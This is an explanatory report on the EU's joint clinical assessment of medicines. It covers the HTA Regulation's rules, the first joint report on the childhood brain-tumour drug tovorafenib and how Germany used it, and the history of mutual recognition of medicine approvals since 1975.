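A country that assesses a medicine that has a published joint report must give the report "due consideration". The European Parliament and Council explain that the report should be part of the documentation for the national assessment, and that the agency should consider it. The report's content is not binding. A country may decide which parts are relevant to its own health system, so country A can skip the comparison with the injection. If the joint report is late, the national procedure can go ahead without it.

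Countries can add their own clinical analyses, with other patient groups, comparators or outcomes. They may also use a different method if their national process requires it, and can ask the company for the extra evidence they need for this. This exception is fairly wide, since an agency that dislikes the joint analysis of the tablet could redo much of it with a different method and present the result as complementary.

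The rules on evidence are much stricter. A country may not ask a company for anything it has already submitted at EU level, and the company may not submit the same material again nationally. There are exceptions for clarifications and for programmes that give patients a medicine before authorization. The regulation therefore does more to prevent duplicate submissions than duplicate assessments, since agencies can still repeat each other's work. For companies this is a clear improvement on EUnetHTA, whose joint dossier came on top of all the national ones.

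Within 30 days of finishing a national assessment, countries must also send the Coordination Group information on it, including how they considered the joint report. The Commission must publish an overview of uptake at the end of each year. This legal duty to report regularly should produce better data than EUnetHTA's surveys did, although a description of how an agency considered a joint report does not measure how much work the report saved.

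Dissenting opinions now let a national agency see that other experts doubted an estimate before the agency relies on it. Under the 2018 proposal, a majority could have approved a report over the objections of, say, eleven countries, and readers might not have learned why those countries objected. The legislators describe dissent as an exceptional measure and limit it to opinions that are fully justified on scientific grounds, so a country cannot dissent because it finds a medicine too expensive.

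### Phase-in and first reports

The system takes in medicines in three stages, according to the date on which the company applies to the EMA:

- **12 January 2025:** cancer medicines with new active substances, and advanced therapies, such as gene and cell therapies
- **13 January 2028:** orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases
- **13 January 2030:** the other new medicines that go through the EU-wide authorization procedure

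The asthma tablet would therefore have to wait until 2030. The Commission can include a medicine earlier if the medicine could address an unmet medical need or a public health emergency, or would have a significant impact on health systems. Certain high-risk medical devices and diagnostic tests also qualify, but the Commission selects these individually, at least every two years. One possible ground for selection is that a device contains AI software.

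The first report was published on 9 June 2026, about a year and a half after the regulation began to apply. *HTA Regulation* (Spony, 2026), a Commission presentation on the first year, listed 13 assessments under way and none finished in February 2026. *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation* (Barbuto, 2026) reported that 18 had been started by late June, of which one had led to the published report, three had stopped and 14 were continuing. Nine of the 18 concerned orphan medicines, which the regulation covers before 2028 only if they are also cancer drugs or advanced therapies.

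The pace then picked up. A sixth report, on an ovarian cancer treatment, was out by 1 December 2026, as Redacción Médica's *Europa guía su evaluación de tecnologías sanitarias* (2026) reported. That makes five reports in under six months, compared with 16 medicine assessments in the five years of EUnetHTA's last Joint Action.

The slow start mostly reflects the design, since a JCA cannot finish before the EMA has done its work. A stopped assessment does not necessarily mean that cooperation failed, because the process also ends if a company withdraws its application or the EMA's review is negative. The number of reports is a poor measure of whether the system works. Companies and agencies now have to take part, so reports will appear whether or not anyone finds them useful. Figures on national use matter more, but six reports are too few to judge it.

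### Criticisms and replies

Much of the criticism so far concerns capacity. *Supporting the Implementation and Addressing the Challenges of the EU HTA Regulation* (Julian, Toumi and colleagues, 2026), an editorial by academics, patient representatives and others, supports the regulation but argues that companies get too little advice before they start their trials. The regulation provides for this advice through joint scientific consultations, the equivalent of EUnetHTA's early dialogues. A company that learns early about the monthly injection can include it in its trial instead of having to rely on an indirect estimate afterwards.

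Companies could apply for this advice in only two periods in 2025. Julian and colleagues explain that the Coordination Group was short of staff and therefore gave the advice a lower priority. There were four periods in 2026, and Barbuto counted seven consultations started in 2025 and seven more in the first half of 2026. The supply is growing, but trials take a long time, so a company that could not get advice in 2025 may bring the resulting gaps to a JCA around the end of the decade.

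The same shortage affects the assessments. Julian and colleagues point out that participation is uneven because staff, skills and experience are spread unevenly across the EU. They had noticed a lack of eastern Europeans in leading positions, which the election of a Polish co-chair for the subgroup on scientific consultations has begun to correct. According to Barbuto, 15 member states had provided an assessor or co-assessor by February, when fewer assessments had started. That is a good spread for a young system. But eighteen assessments need 36 such appointments, an average of more than two for each of the 15 countries, and the workload will grow considerably in 2028 and 2030.

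Uneven participation does not necessarily make the reports less useful. A small agency that could never review every new cancer drug by itself may gain more from a joint report than a large one. But it risks losing influence over what the report covers. If it lacks the staff to answer the PICO survey properly, the report may omit the comparison its doctors need, and the agency would then have to do that work alone.

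Another problem is that the JCA runs in parallel with the EMA's review, so companies and assessors can remain unsure of the PICOs until late in the process, as Julian and colleagues complain. If, for example, the EMA's committee concludes that the asthma tablet is suitable only for patients who still have attacks despite the injection, the injection may no longer make sense as a comparator. The subgroup then has to decide whether to carry on or set new questions. If it sets new ones, the company has between 7 and 30 days to update its dossier.

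If the joint assessment waited until the EMA had finished, its report would arrive months after authorization, as EUnetHTA's early reports often did, when many national agencies had already begun their own work. The EU accepts some wasted effort so that reports arrive on time. The rules limit the waste a little by having the EMA warn the secretariat of any issue that might change the approved use. This seems the better choice for a product whose approval is as predictable as that of most new medicines.

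The methods are also disputed. Julian and colleagues report concerns about the evidence behind the group's guidance. Some critics say that the guidance follows Germany's approach, which would be awkward for countries more willing to accept indirect comparisons or studies without randomisation. In 2018, the Bundestag had feared the opposite. The regulation favours randomised, blinded trials with a direct comparison, but it does not exclude observational studies, and it calls for methods suited to rare diseases and advanced therapies, where data are often scarce. A country that disagrees with the joint method can also run its own analysis if its national process requires one. The company has less flexibility, because it must submit what the joint guidance requires regardless of which countries later use the result.

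The least settled question is what "due consideration" requires of a country. Suppose country B attaches the joint report on the tablet, writes one sentence saying it has considered the report, and then repeats the whole analysis. On a narrow reading of the law, B has complied because the report is on file and someone has looked at it. On a broader reading, B must give reasons for departing from the joint findings. The duty to report how it considered them supports the broader reading, but the regulation does not specify how detailed the explanation must be.

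It is also unclear who could challenge B's decision for ignoring the report. If the manufacturer sued in a national court, the legislators' statement that a joint report "should have no external impact" on applicants or on anyone other than the member states would count against its claim. The governments' negotiating text went further and described the reports as having "purely internal administrative effect" in national assessments, but the Council of the European Union recorded that the negotiators removed those words in the final deal. The manufacturer could argue that the deletion was deliberate and that the reports therefore have some legal effect outside the agency.

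For now, the pressure on countries comes mostly from publicity. Member states have until January 2027 to tell the Commission how much the joint reports have added to their national work, and the Commission must report to the Parliament and the Council a year later.

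## Tovorafenib: the first joint clinical assessment and its national use

The first joint report was on tovorafenib (brand name Ojemda), which treats low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour that mostly affects children. The drug blocks RAF kinases, proteins that drive the growth of tumours with certain changes in the BRAF gene. The drug company Ipsen holds the European authorisation, which covers patients aged six months and older whose tumour has such a change and has progressed after at least one earlier drug treatment.

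The assessment started in March 2025, two months after the regulation began to apply. Ireland's National Centre for Pharmacoeconomics was the assessor and Germany's IQWiG the co-assessor. One carer and one specialist in childhood cancer commented on the research questions and the draft, according to the Croatian public health institute's translation of the official summary, *Prijevod sažetka izvješća o Zajedničkoj kliničkoj procjeni zemalja članica Europske unije* (Hrvatski zavod za javno zdravstvo, 2026). The medicine received a conditional authorisation on 20 April 2026, according to EMA's *Ojemda (tovorafenib)* (2026). The Coordination Group endorsed the joint report ten days later. The Commission finished its procedural check on 19 May and published the report on 9 June, according to the European Commission's *Joint Clinical Assessment report on tovorafenib (Ojemda)* (2026).

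The approved use differs slightly from the one Ipsen applied for. The application covered patients who had already received a drug treatment, and the final wording also requires that the tumour progressed after it. Critics of the regulation had worried about such late changes, but the subgroup decided it could keep its questions unchanged.

### Eight questions and one trial

Nearly everything known about tovorafenib's effects in these patients comes from FIREFLY-1, a trial in which everyone took the drug. The EMA reports that 40 of the 77 patients in the trial's main group responded to treatment. No tumour disappeared, but 29 shrank by at least half and 11 by a quarter to a half. These tumours had grown before treatment, so the regulator had good reason to think the drug works. But without a control group, the trial could not show whether the drug works better than the alternatives, which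 a JCA has to establish.

The member states asked for eight comparisons, covering three groups of patients. The groups depend on the tumour's genetic change, because patients with the V600E mutation can take a combination of two targeted drugs, dabrafenib and trametinib.

| Patients | PICO | Comparator | Did Ipsen submit a comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients in the proposed use | 1 | Doctor's choice among six treatments | No |
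| | 2 | Doctor's choice among four of those six | No |
| | 3 | Carboplatin with vincristine | No |
| | 4 | Vinblastine | No |
| Over 1 year old, V600E mutation | 5 | Dabrafenib with trametinib | Yes |
| | 6 | Doctor's choice between two chemotherapies | No |
| Other BRAF changes | 7 | Trametinib | Yes, but the assessors excluded it |
| | 8 | Doctor's choice between two chemotherapies | No |

PICOs 1 and 2 differ only in whether the doctor can also choose everolimus, or bevacizumab with chemotherapy. The outcomes also reflect what countries wanted, and include fatigue, measured with a questionnaire that can be used to calculate quality-adjusted life years, the unit that many agencies use to judge cost-effectiveness. The JCA itself may not consider costs, but a country that does could ask for the clinical number it uses in its economic model.

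Eight PICOs is a modest number. *Access in all areas?* (Ramagopalan et al., 2026) recalls industry warnings of thirty or more for a single drug, and a Coordination Group practice exercise on a liver cancer drug had produced thirteen. The difficulty with tovorafenib was the lack of evidence. Ipsen tried to assemble a control group from records of patients treated outside trials. One American database looked promising, but it had too few patients with BRAF changes and did not follow them for long enough.

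For PICO 7, Ipsen compared tovorafenib with trametinib, using a trial reported only in conference abstracts. Under the Coordination Group's guidance, assessors should exclude such studies because an abstract has too little detail for anyone to check the results. Ipsen asked for an exception because the disease is rare, but the assessors refused. The abstracts also gave no patient characteristic except age, so Ipsen could not adjust for any other difference between the trials. The refusal left countries that use trametinib without a comparison, but it was probably right, because including the result in an official report would have lent credibility to a number that nobody can check. An AI test score published without the test settings would be uncheckable for the same reason.

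### An unanchored comparison

That left PICO 5, for which Ipsen used an unanchored matching-adjusted indirect comparison. In the asthma example, a comparison would be anchored if one trial compared the tablet with the inhaler alone and another compared the monthly injection with the inhaler alone. The inhaler would be the anchor, and an analyst could work out how much each treatment adds to it and compare the two gains. Even if one trial recruited sicker patients, its inhaler group would be sicker too, so much of the difference would cancel out.

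Neither FIREFLY-1 nor the trial of dabrafenib with trametinib had a control group, so Ipsen could only make an unanchored comparison between the results in one group of patients and those in the other. Any difference between the patients could be mistaken for a difference between the drugs.

Matching is meant to reduce this problem. Ipsen had individual records for its own patients but only published averages for the 36 patients in the other trial. An analyst in this position gives each of the company's patients a weight so that the group's weighted averages match the published ones. Suppose 3 of 12 tovorafenib patients are girls, compared with half of the patients in the other trial. If each girl counts three times as much as each boy, the 3 girls together count as much as the 9 boys, and the groups match on sex.

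Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result now depends heavily on three children. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here the weights add up to 18 and their squares to 36, so the effective sample size is 324 ÷ 36 = 9, meaning the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from nine equally weighted patients.

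Ipsen's main analysis matched the groups on five characteristics: age, sex, earlier surgery, earlier radiotherapy and a score for how well patients manage daily life. FIREFLY-1 had 12 suitable patients, but few resembled the patients in the other trial on all five. Most of the weight therefore fell on a few children, which reduced the effective sample size from 12 to 5.81. In a sample this small, one unusual patient can change the result.

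Weighting also cannot correct for factors the analyst leaves out. Ipsen did not adjust for tumour type, tumour location or earlier chemotherapy, all of which can affect how patients fare. The other trial also included a few patients with high-grade glioma, a far more aggressive disease, and a few who had never had drug treatment. Ipsen could not remove these patients because it did not have their individual records.

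### Results by outcome

The table shows the main results for PICO 5. The tovorafenib figures are unweighted counts, but the estimated effects come from the weighted analysis.

| Outcome | Tovorafenib | Dabrafenib with trametinib | Estimated effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall survival | – | – | No comparison |
| Median time to progression or death | 13.7 months (12 patients) | 36.9 months (36 patients) | Hazard ratio 4.88 (2.14 to 11.14) |
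| Tumour response, judged by the trial doctors | 4 of 10 | 19 of 36 | Odds ratio 0.56 (0.08 to 3.84) |
| Tumour response, judged by an independent committee | 5 of 10 | 7 of 36 | Odds ratio 7.26 (0.98 to 53.68) |
| Severe side effects | 20 of 22 | 22 of 36 | Odds ratio 12.65 (2.30 to 69.58) |
| Serious side effects, such as those needing hospital care | 13 of 22 | 15 of 36 | Odds ratio 3.04 (0.77 to 12.10) |
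| Stopping treatment for good because of side effects | 3 of 22 | 8 of 36 | Odds ratio 0.58 (0.11 to 3.03) |
| Quality of life, symptoms, fatigue | – | – | No comparison |

The hazard ratio for progression was 4.88, meaning that at any given time, patients taking tovorafenib were almost five times as likely to progress or die as those on the combination. But this measure assumes that the ratio stays constant, and Ipsen itself thought it probably did not. The assessors calculated that tovorafenib was slightly ahead after six months (94% of patients alive without progression, against 86%) and slightly behind after twelve (76% against 83%), though chance could explain either gap. They considered the average time without progression potentially more reliable than the hazard ratio. It was 6.6 months shorter with tovorafenib, with an interval from 0.1 to 13.2 months.

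The response figures are harder to interpret. In the trial of the combination, the treating doctors counted 19 responses and an independent committee counted 7, and nobody knows why they differ. Tovorafenib looks worse than the combination by the doctors' count and much better by the committee's. Both counts also rely on criteria designed for high-grade glioma. AI evaluators can run into the same problem if two graders score the same answers differently.

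Ramagopalan and colleagues say that only progression reached nominal statistical significance. In the official summary, severe side effects also reached it, and both results were unfavorable to tovorafenib. The assessors warned that none of these estimates necessarily reflects an effect of the drugs.

The assessors spent much of their effort finding faults in Ipsen's analysis. They rejected one response analysis because its methods were flawed. They also rejected a check on hidden differences between the trials because it contained several errors and drew incorrect conclusions. They found that Ipsen had left nine eligible patients out of the response comparison without an adequate reason, and had not compared the trial doctors' own judgments of progression, although both trials had recorded them. This kind of work is worth sharing because it takes specialists, its results do not depend on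 any country's budget, and without a joint report each national agency would have had to find the errors itself.

### A dispute about the framework

Critics blame the framework for the meagre result. *The Template, Not the Exception*, an essay from June 2026, argues that the outcome was foreseeable from the framework's design and did not depend on the product. Ramagopalan and colleagues suggest that a comparative assessment may be structurally unable to show the benefit of a rare childhood cancer drug that regulators approved on uncontrolled data. They fear that some payers will treat "no proven added benefit" as a reason to offer a low price.

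*What the first EU JCA reveals about assessing precision oncology*, an analysis by the British health economics institute OHE, focuses on the division of patients into subgroups. Fewer than 20% of the patients in the two relevant arms of FIREFLY-1 were covered by the one question the assessors could examine. OHE accepts that different mutations call for different comparisons, but warns against judging each narrow group in isolation, because the evidence then becomes "a fraction of a fraction".

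However, the framework did not create the gaps, since a national agency would also have found no data comparing tovorafenib with vinblastine. Health ministries benefit from knowing that nobody can yet say how the two drugs compare, even if the company would have preferred a different finding.

A narrower complaint is more convincing. Walker and McCool point out in *First EU Joint Clinical Assessment report exposes challenges in generating comparative evidence* that the assessors left out single-arm results wherever no comparison was possible. The report therefore contains no results for most patients. A country that wants to know how the 77 children in the main group fared, and how far to trust those figures, has to use the EMA's documents or examine the trial itself. The assessors could have described and criticised that evidence once for every country without claiming that it showed an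 advantage over other drugs.

Some reactions were positive. In *Patient organisations' joint statement on the first Joint Clinical Assessment (JCA) report*, patient organisations from the HTA Stakeholder Network welcomed the publication and the efforts to involve patients and carers. Beate Wieseler, who heads drug assessment at IQWiG, called the collaboration "excellent" (IQWiG, 2026), though as co-assessor the institute was judging its own work. According to Becaris Publishing, the Commission also released the company's dossier, the company's comments on factual errors and the assessors' replies. Other agencies can therefore check how the assessors reached their conclusions. In the first stage of the German procedure, the dossier mattered more than the report.

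### Germany assesses the trial again

Germany's national procedure for tovorafenib began on 15 May 2026, 25 days after the EU authorisation and 25 days before the joint report was published. Under a German ordinance, the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA) therefore could not consider the report in its clinical assessment, as G-BA's *Nutzenbewertung von Arzneimitteln mit neuen Wirkstoffen nach § 35a SGB V* (2026) explains. By 15 May, the Coordination Group had already endorsed the report, which IQWiG had helped to write, and only publication remained.

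Even if the Commission had published the report on the day it finished its check, the report would have been four days late. Under the EU timetable, any company that launches in Germany within a few weeks of authorisation can do so before the joint report is published. The regulation has shortened the delays seen under EUnetHTA but has not removed them. Germany could solve the problem by letting the G-BA use an endorsed report before publication, or add a report that is published midway through its assessment.

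The G-BA carried out the German clinical assessment itself. IQWiG normally assesses new medicines for the G-BA, but tovorafenib is an orphan medicine, and the G-BA usually assesses those until their sales pass €30 million in twelve months. It asked IQWiG only to check the number of patients and the costs.

The G-BA and the joint assessors examined the same trial but used different parts of it.

| | Joint assessment | German clinical assessment |
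|---|---|---|
| Authors | Irish and German HTA bodies | G-BA |
| Data up to | 10 May 2024 | 6 June 2025 |
| Tovorafenib patients | 10 to 22, depending on the outcome | 137, from both relevant arms |
| Comparator | Dabrafenib with trametinib | None |
| Main outcomes | Progression, tumour response, side effects | Overall survival, side effects |

The dates differ because FIREFLY-1 is still running. Ipsen based its EU dossier on the trial's two-year data, which the EMA also used. Another year of data was available by the time of the German procedure, and the G-BA used the newer set. In mid-November, shortly after the German decision, OncLive's *Tovorafenib Sustains Treatment-Free Intervals in R/R BRAF-Altered Pediatric Low-Grade Glioma* (2026) reported a four-year update, in which many patients had stayed off therapy after a planned stop. The final analysis is due in 2027. A joint report on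 a product that is still under study will always be out of date for some users, and this matters for AI evaluations because AI models change faster than medicines.

The difference in outcomes is a matter of principle. The G-BA disregarded tumour response and progression because the investigators judged them largely from scans, and a change on a scan does not necessarily mean the child feels different. It accepted that eyesight matters to patients, since these tumours often grow along the optic pathway, but the trial's eye tests were not standardised and it was unclear which patients the results included. It also set aside quality of life, symptoms and fatigue because fewer than 70% of patients had completed the questionnaires even at the start, which left survival and side effects.

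The joint assessors and the G-BA disagreed about which measurements count, although both would call their work assessment. Gsteiger and colleagues described this difficulty in separating assessment from appraisal. Germany did not need the progression result, but a country that pays for drugs that delay tumour growth would want it.

The indirect comparison played no part in the German assessment. Ipsen mentioned it in its German dossier only as background on German treatment, not to claim an added benefit, and the G-BA also excluded it. For orphan medicines below the sales threshold, the G-BA does not specify a comparator and relies only on the studies behind the authorisation. The JCA had been set up to compare tovorafenib with other treatments, which German law did not require.

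IQWiG's *Tovorafenib (malignes Gliom)* (2026) covers the local part of the work, including a review of Ipsen's estimate of how many children in Germany would qualify for the drug. The company started from the 13.7 million people under 18 in Germany and narrowed the number step by step to those who had low-grade glioma, a BRAF change, previous drug treatment, tumour progression and statutory health insurance, which left between 6 and 156. IQWiG considered the lower figure too low because it counted only children diagnosed in the current year, and it considered the upper figure uncertain. A joint report could not have supplied this estimate, which affects the German budget far more than any of the odds ratios do.

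### The German decision

On 5 November 2026, the G-BA announced its decision that tovorafenib has an added benefit whose extent is not quantifiable. According to the headline of its *Europäische Nutzenbewertung von Arzneimitteln*, this was the first time it had included a JCA report in a national procedure.

German law treats the authorisation of an orphan medicine as proof of an added benefit as long as sales stay under the €30 million threshold, as the committee's chair, Sonja Optendrenk, explained in Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Arzneimittelbewertung* (2026). Only the extent of tovorafenib's added benefit was therefore open to debate. The joint report had found no demonstrated advantage on any outcome, but Germany could accept every number in it and still conclude that the drug has an added benefit, because parliament had already decided to favour treatments for rare diseases.

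The JCA probably did not change the result, because the law settled that there was a benefit, and a trial without a control group gives little basis for measuring its size. "Included" may therefore mean anything from a careful discussion to an entry in the file. The regulation's "due consideration" is ambiguous in the same way. The decision also did not determine whether children could get the drug, because German statutory insurance had been paying for it since May.

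The joint report could become more important if sales pass the threshold. The presumption would then end, and tovorafenib would undergo a full German assessment against a comparator that the G-BA chooses. The weaknesses that the Irish and German assessors found in Ipsen's comparison would matter a great deal in that assessment, unless better evidence has appeared by then.

### Other countries and later reports

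There is little evidence of how countries outside Germany have used the report. Croatia's public health institute has translated the report's summary and published it under its own name. This is a modest but practical use, since some agencies have to work in their national language. The translation does not show whether Croatia will pay for the drug or carry out its own clinical review. France, Italy and Ireland do not appear to have published any decisions that draw on the report yet.

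Two of the later assessments differed greatly in scope, even though both drugs treat small-cell lung cancer. The JCA of tarlatamab covered four populations and seven PICOs, while the JCA of lurbinectedin had a single PICO, which a randomised trial answered. When a company's trial includes the comparator that every country needs, the assessors can focus on how well it was run, and one report can serve all the countries.

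The number of PICOs is still a poor guide to how useful a report will be. Tovorafenib had eight, only one more than tarlatamab, but its trial had no control group and so could not directly answer any of them. Ramagopalan and colleagues conclude that the real constraint is the availability of usable comparative evidence, and advise companies to plan for it when they design their trials. That is sensible advice for common cancers, but it may be impossible to follow for a tumour with perhaps a few dozen eligible patients a year in a large country, unless trials recruit across many countries.

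### How much duplication remained

Germany's clinical assessors used the shared test results but not the joint assessment report, two of the four things that one authority can take from another. The report was not yet public, so the G-BA used the dossier that Ipsen had written for the joint assessment.

The joint assessment does not seem to have saved even the company much work. Ipsen's *Tovorafenib (Ojemda) Modul 4 A* (2026), the clinical part of its German dossier, is 172 pages long. It includes results from both the two-year data behind the EU dossier and the newer three-year data. The regulation forbids companies from submitting the same material twice, but a new analysis of old data may count as different material. The three-year results were not in the EU dossier, so Germany could reasonably ask for them.

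Some of the assessors' work also overlapped. Both teams had to understand how FIREFLY-1 was run, and both examined whether criteria designed for high-grade glioma suit a slow-growing tumour in children. One good analysis of that second question could have served every country. The joint assessors treated the use of the high-grade criteria as a source of uncertainty. The G-BA found that response rates were about 20% higher with those criteria than with the ones for low-grade tumours, and it preferred criteria made specifically for children.

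Most of the German assessment, however, did not repeat the joint one, because it covered different patients, later data and different outcomes. The G-BA could not have saved much time by reading the JCA report first, because the report contained little about the uncontrolled results Germany relied on.

The first countries to decide are probably not the ones that benefit most from the joint report. Germany is an unfavourable test because its procedure starts so soon after authorisation that the report is likely to be late, and its rules for orphan medicines make comparisons largely irrelevant. Countries where medicines arrive later will have the report from the beginning. Small agencies may rely on it almost completely, but their use of it will be harder to detect because they publish less.

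A single national decision also cannot show whether JCAs make countries' conclusions more alike, speed up access or reduce the total work. A better test would be a medicine with a randomised trial, no legal presumption of benefit, and a joint report published before the national procedures begin. If agencies still redid the clinical analysis under those conditions, late publication and missing data could not be the reason.

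## Medicine approvals: mutual recognition in the EU since 1975

Since 1975, European countries have been trying to share the decision to let a medicine onto the market, which is more demanding than sharing a review of evidence. Under mutual recognition, if country A authorizes the asthma tablet, country B must allow its sale too, even if B's own experts would have rejected it.

Recognizing the approval would not oblige B to pay for the tablet, so B would give up less than if it adopted another country's appraisal. Recognition is also worth less to the company. The Commission of the European Communities complained in its *Report on the Approximation of the Laws Relating to Proprietary Medicinal Products* (1980) that a country could keep a medicine out just as effectively by refusing to reimburse it as by refusing to authorize it.

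### The multi-state procedure

By 1961 it was clear that thalidomide, a sedative marketed as exceptionally safe, caused severe birth defects. Few European countries had effective controls on new medicines at the time. In 1965, the members of the European Economic Community, which later became part of the EU, agreed that each would require medicines to be authorized before sale. They meant this as groundwork for recognizing each other's approvals. But the common rules required clinical studies without specifying what they had to contain, and more detailed rules on trials came only in 1975.

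The Council of the European Communities' *Second Council Directive of 20 May 1975* (1975) created the first recognition procedure. A company with an authorization in one country could ask that country to forward its file to at least five others. The file went through a new Committee for Proprietary Medicinal Products, made up of representatives of the member states and the Commission. Each receiving country had 120 days to object, on the same grounds it could use to refuse any other medicine. If a country objected, the committee had 60 days to give an opinion, and the countries then had 30 days to decide. The process could therefore take 210 days, and a country that had objected could still refuse the medicine.

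The committee's opinions were not binding. If its members disagreed, it passed on their separate views. An agency that lost the argument in the committee could still refuse the medicine without consequence, but if it gave in, it would have to answer at home for a product it had doubted. The company had no right to address the committee.

Companies hardly used the procedure. The Commission of the European Communities counted eight applications by September 1980, after nearly four years. *Mutual Recognition and the Ever-incomplete Internal Market for Pharmaceuticals*, a legal history, mentions only four cases in the first four years, each with at least one objection, and puts the total over eight years at 41 applications. The two early counts may differ because one includes unfinished cases.

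In 1980, the Commission proposed real recognition: a medicine authorized in one country under the common rules would, with certain exceptions, be allowed in all the others. The drug industry wanted this, but the committee representing consumers was completely opposed and preferred a European registration office. The Commission thought such an office would be far too expensive because the national agencies would have to continue alongside it.

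Governments settled for a limited reform. Under the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 26 October 1983* (1983), a company needed to apply in only two further countries and could now explain its case to the committee. For new active substances, the first country had to share its assessment report. The other countries had to take the first authorization into "due consideration", the same phrase that EU legislators later used for JCAs. They could still object, and each decided for itself how to act on the committee's opinion.

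The reform, which also gave the multi-state procedure its name, did not work. According to the same legal history, receiving countries raised objections in every case. This is a reason to doubt that a duty of due consideration will change how agencies behave. The comparison is a little unfair to JCAs, however, because the multi-state procedure, unlike JCAs, was supposed to produce the same decision everywhere.

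In a 1987 variant for biotechnology medicines, the committee discussed the application before the first country made its decision. Its opinions were still not binding, but national authorities followed them more often. The legal history attributes this to the products being so new that countries had few earlier decisions to defend. The timing may also have helped, because no agency had yet committed itself to an answer.

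### Two new routes in 1995

Governments adopted a more radical reform in 1993, which took effect in 1995. It replaced recognition with a single European decision for some medicines. For the rest, it kept national decisions but added a way to force countries to agree.

Under the centralized procedure, a company applies to the EMA, whose scientific committee includes experts from all the national authorities. The committee chooses two members, called rapporteurs, to lead the assessment, and staff at their home agencies do most of it. The committee then gives an opinion, by majority vote if necessary, and the Commission issues one authorization for the whole EU. National experts can influence the decision at several stages, but no single country can block the result or opt out of it.

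Open splits have been uncommon. *Regulatory Europeanization, National Autonomy and Regulatory Effectiveness* (Feick, 2002) reports that the committee reached 107 of its 123 positive opinions between 1995 and 1999 by consensus. The procedure was at first compulsory only for biotechnology medicines and optional for other innovative ones. It is now also compulsory for, among others, orphan medicines and new active substances for cancer and diabetes. JCAs start from these central applications, so countries that disagree about a drug's value have at least accepted the same approval.

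Since 1998, the mutual recognition procedure has been compulsory for other medicines that a company wants to sell in several countries after one of them has authorized the product. That country, called the reference member state, sends its assessment report to the other countries the company has chosen, which have 90 days to recognize the approval. They may refuse only because of a "potential serious risk to public health", which means a significant probability that a serious hazard from the medicine will affect public health. If the countries cannot agree, the EMA's committee arbitrates, and the result binds them all.

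Arbitration was rarely used at first. Feick counts ten referrals between 1995 and 2001, against 1,399 completed procedures. Countries still objected to applications, but a company could avoid arbitration by withdrawing from the objecting country and keeping its approvals elsewhere. Arbitration took time and could end with the company shut out of every market. Companies withdrew from at least one country in 47% of the procedures completed in 1998 and 30.5% of those completed in 2000.

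Those percentages make the procedure look worse than it was, because a company might apply in ten countries and withdraw from only one. Companies withdrew 7.6% of all national applications in 2000, so most countries recognized most approvals.

France accounted for almost half of the withdrawals in a six-month sample from 2000. Its agency would not accept a generic medicine whose official product information differed from the original brand's. Feick links this partly to a French rule that lets pharmacists replace a brand with a generic, because substitution becomes impractical if the two leaflets list different uses or side effects. One country's dispensing rules therefore affected a decision that was supposed to concern only quality, safety and efficacy.

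The design was also flawed. The receiving agencies were supposed to rely on the reference country's assessment, but they could not show that a medicine posed a serious risk without examining the file themselves. Feick points out that this practically obliged them to do their own intensive review, and that they found more to dispute as they looked more closely. Even a narrow right to refuse recognition can therefore preserve much of the duplication that recognition is meant to remove.

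In a survey that Feick cites, 29 of 32 companies were satisfied with the centralized procedure, but only 23 of 52 with mutual recognition. Of 15 national authorities, 12 were satisfied with mutual recognition. Feick attributes this to the autonomy it let them keep.

### Comments before approval

In 2004, legislators stopped companies from escaping arbitration by withdrawing their applications in the objecting country. They also added the decentralized procedure for medicines that no member state has authorized yet. One country still leads the assessment, but the others comment before any of them has approved the medicine. If all agree, each grants its own national authorization on the same terms.

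The decentralized procedure solves a problem with mutual recognition. Once the reference country has approved a medicine, the company has a legal right to sell it there. A compromise on, say, the dose then means reopening that approval and persuading all the countries that have already accepted it. In the decentralized procedure, the countries can change the draft before any of them approves the medicine.

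Disputes under either procedure first go to the CMDh, a group with one representative from each member state. It has 60 days to reach a consensus. If it fails, the EMA's committee gives an opinion and the Commission makes a binding decision.

### The refusal of iQur's ribavirin

A dispute over ribavirin, a drug for hepatitis C, went through all these stages. The company iQur applied to sell its own capsules and tablets through the decentralized procedure, with Denmark as the reference country. It relied on an EU rule that lets companies submit published literature instead of running new trials if a medicine is in "well-established use".

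The countries disagreed over a potential serious risk to public health, and the CMDh could not resolve the matter, so the case went to the EMA's committee in December 2007. The committee had to decide whether iQur had shown that doctors had used ribavirin in a systematic and documented way. According to *Reflections on Decisions Made on the Well-Established Use of Medicinal Products*, the evidence had to come from outside clinical trials and compassionate use (the supply of an unauthorized medicine to seriously ill patients). The committee found iQur's evidence insufficient, and the Commission refused the authorization on 24 October 2008.

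That decision also bound Denmark, which had led the assessment. Under the 1975 rules, each country could have made its own decision after reading the committee's opinion. The case also shows how broadly "serious risk" can be interpreted. The ground for refusal was a gap in the company's evidence, and nobody had to prove that the capsules would harm patients. This is defensible, since a regulator that waits for proof of harm is not much use, but it gives a country more room to object than "serious risk" suggests.

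### How often countries object

The best figures come from *An analysis of marketing authorisation applications via the mutual recognition* (Ebbers, Langedijk and colleagues, 2015), which covers all 10,392 mutual recognition and decentralized procedures completed between 2006 and 2013. Countries referred 377 of them (3.6%) to the CMDh. The referral rate fell from 14.5% in 2006 to 1.6% in 2013.

The CMDh reached a consensus on 272 of the 377 cases. The other 105 went to the EMA's committee, which supported approval in 68 and refusal in 37. In total, 70 referrals ended without an authorization, including those in which the company gave up.

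| Main objection | Referrals | Ended without authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of benefits and risks | 83 | 8 (10%) |
| Design of the clinical studies | 64 | 21 (33%) |
| Equivalence to an existing medicine | 64 | 21 (33%) |
| Product information and other regulatory points | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| Quality, manufacturing or packaging | 38 | 3 (8%) |
| Several of these | 88 | 15 (17%) |
| All referrals | 377 | 70 (19%) |

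Objections to the studies were the most likely to prevent a medicine's authorization. A company can rewrite product information during a referral, but it cannot rerun a trial in 60 days. Thirty of the referrals concerned the wording of the official product information, and only one of those ended without an authorization. A missing warning, for example, can matter a great deal to patients, but it is hard to believe that all thirty referrals involved a serious risk to public health.

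Counting referrals also misses disputes that end earlier. In a survey by Ebbers and colleagues, companies reported 208 procedures, and about 11% failed before any referral. In about another 10%, the company withdrew from at least one country, mostly for reasons other than safety. Only 16 of 58 companies replied, and the generics industry's association declined to take part, although generics made up 78% of all procedures. *Licensing failure in the European decentralised procedure* (2015), a Dutch study, gives the estimate some support. It found that 48 of 492 procedures led by the Netherlands failed between 2008 and 2012, and in 40 of those the company withdrew.

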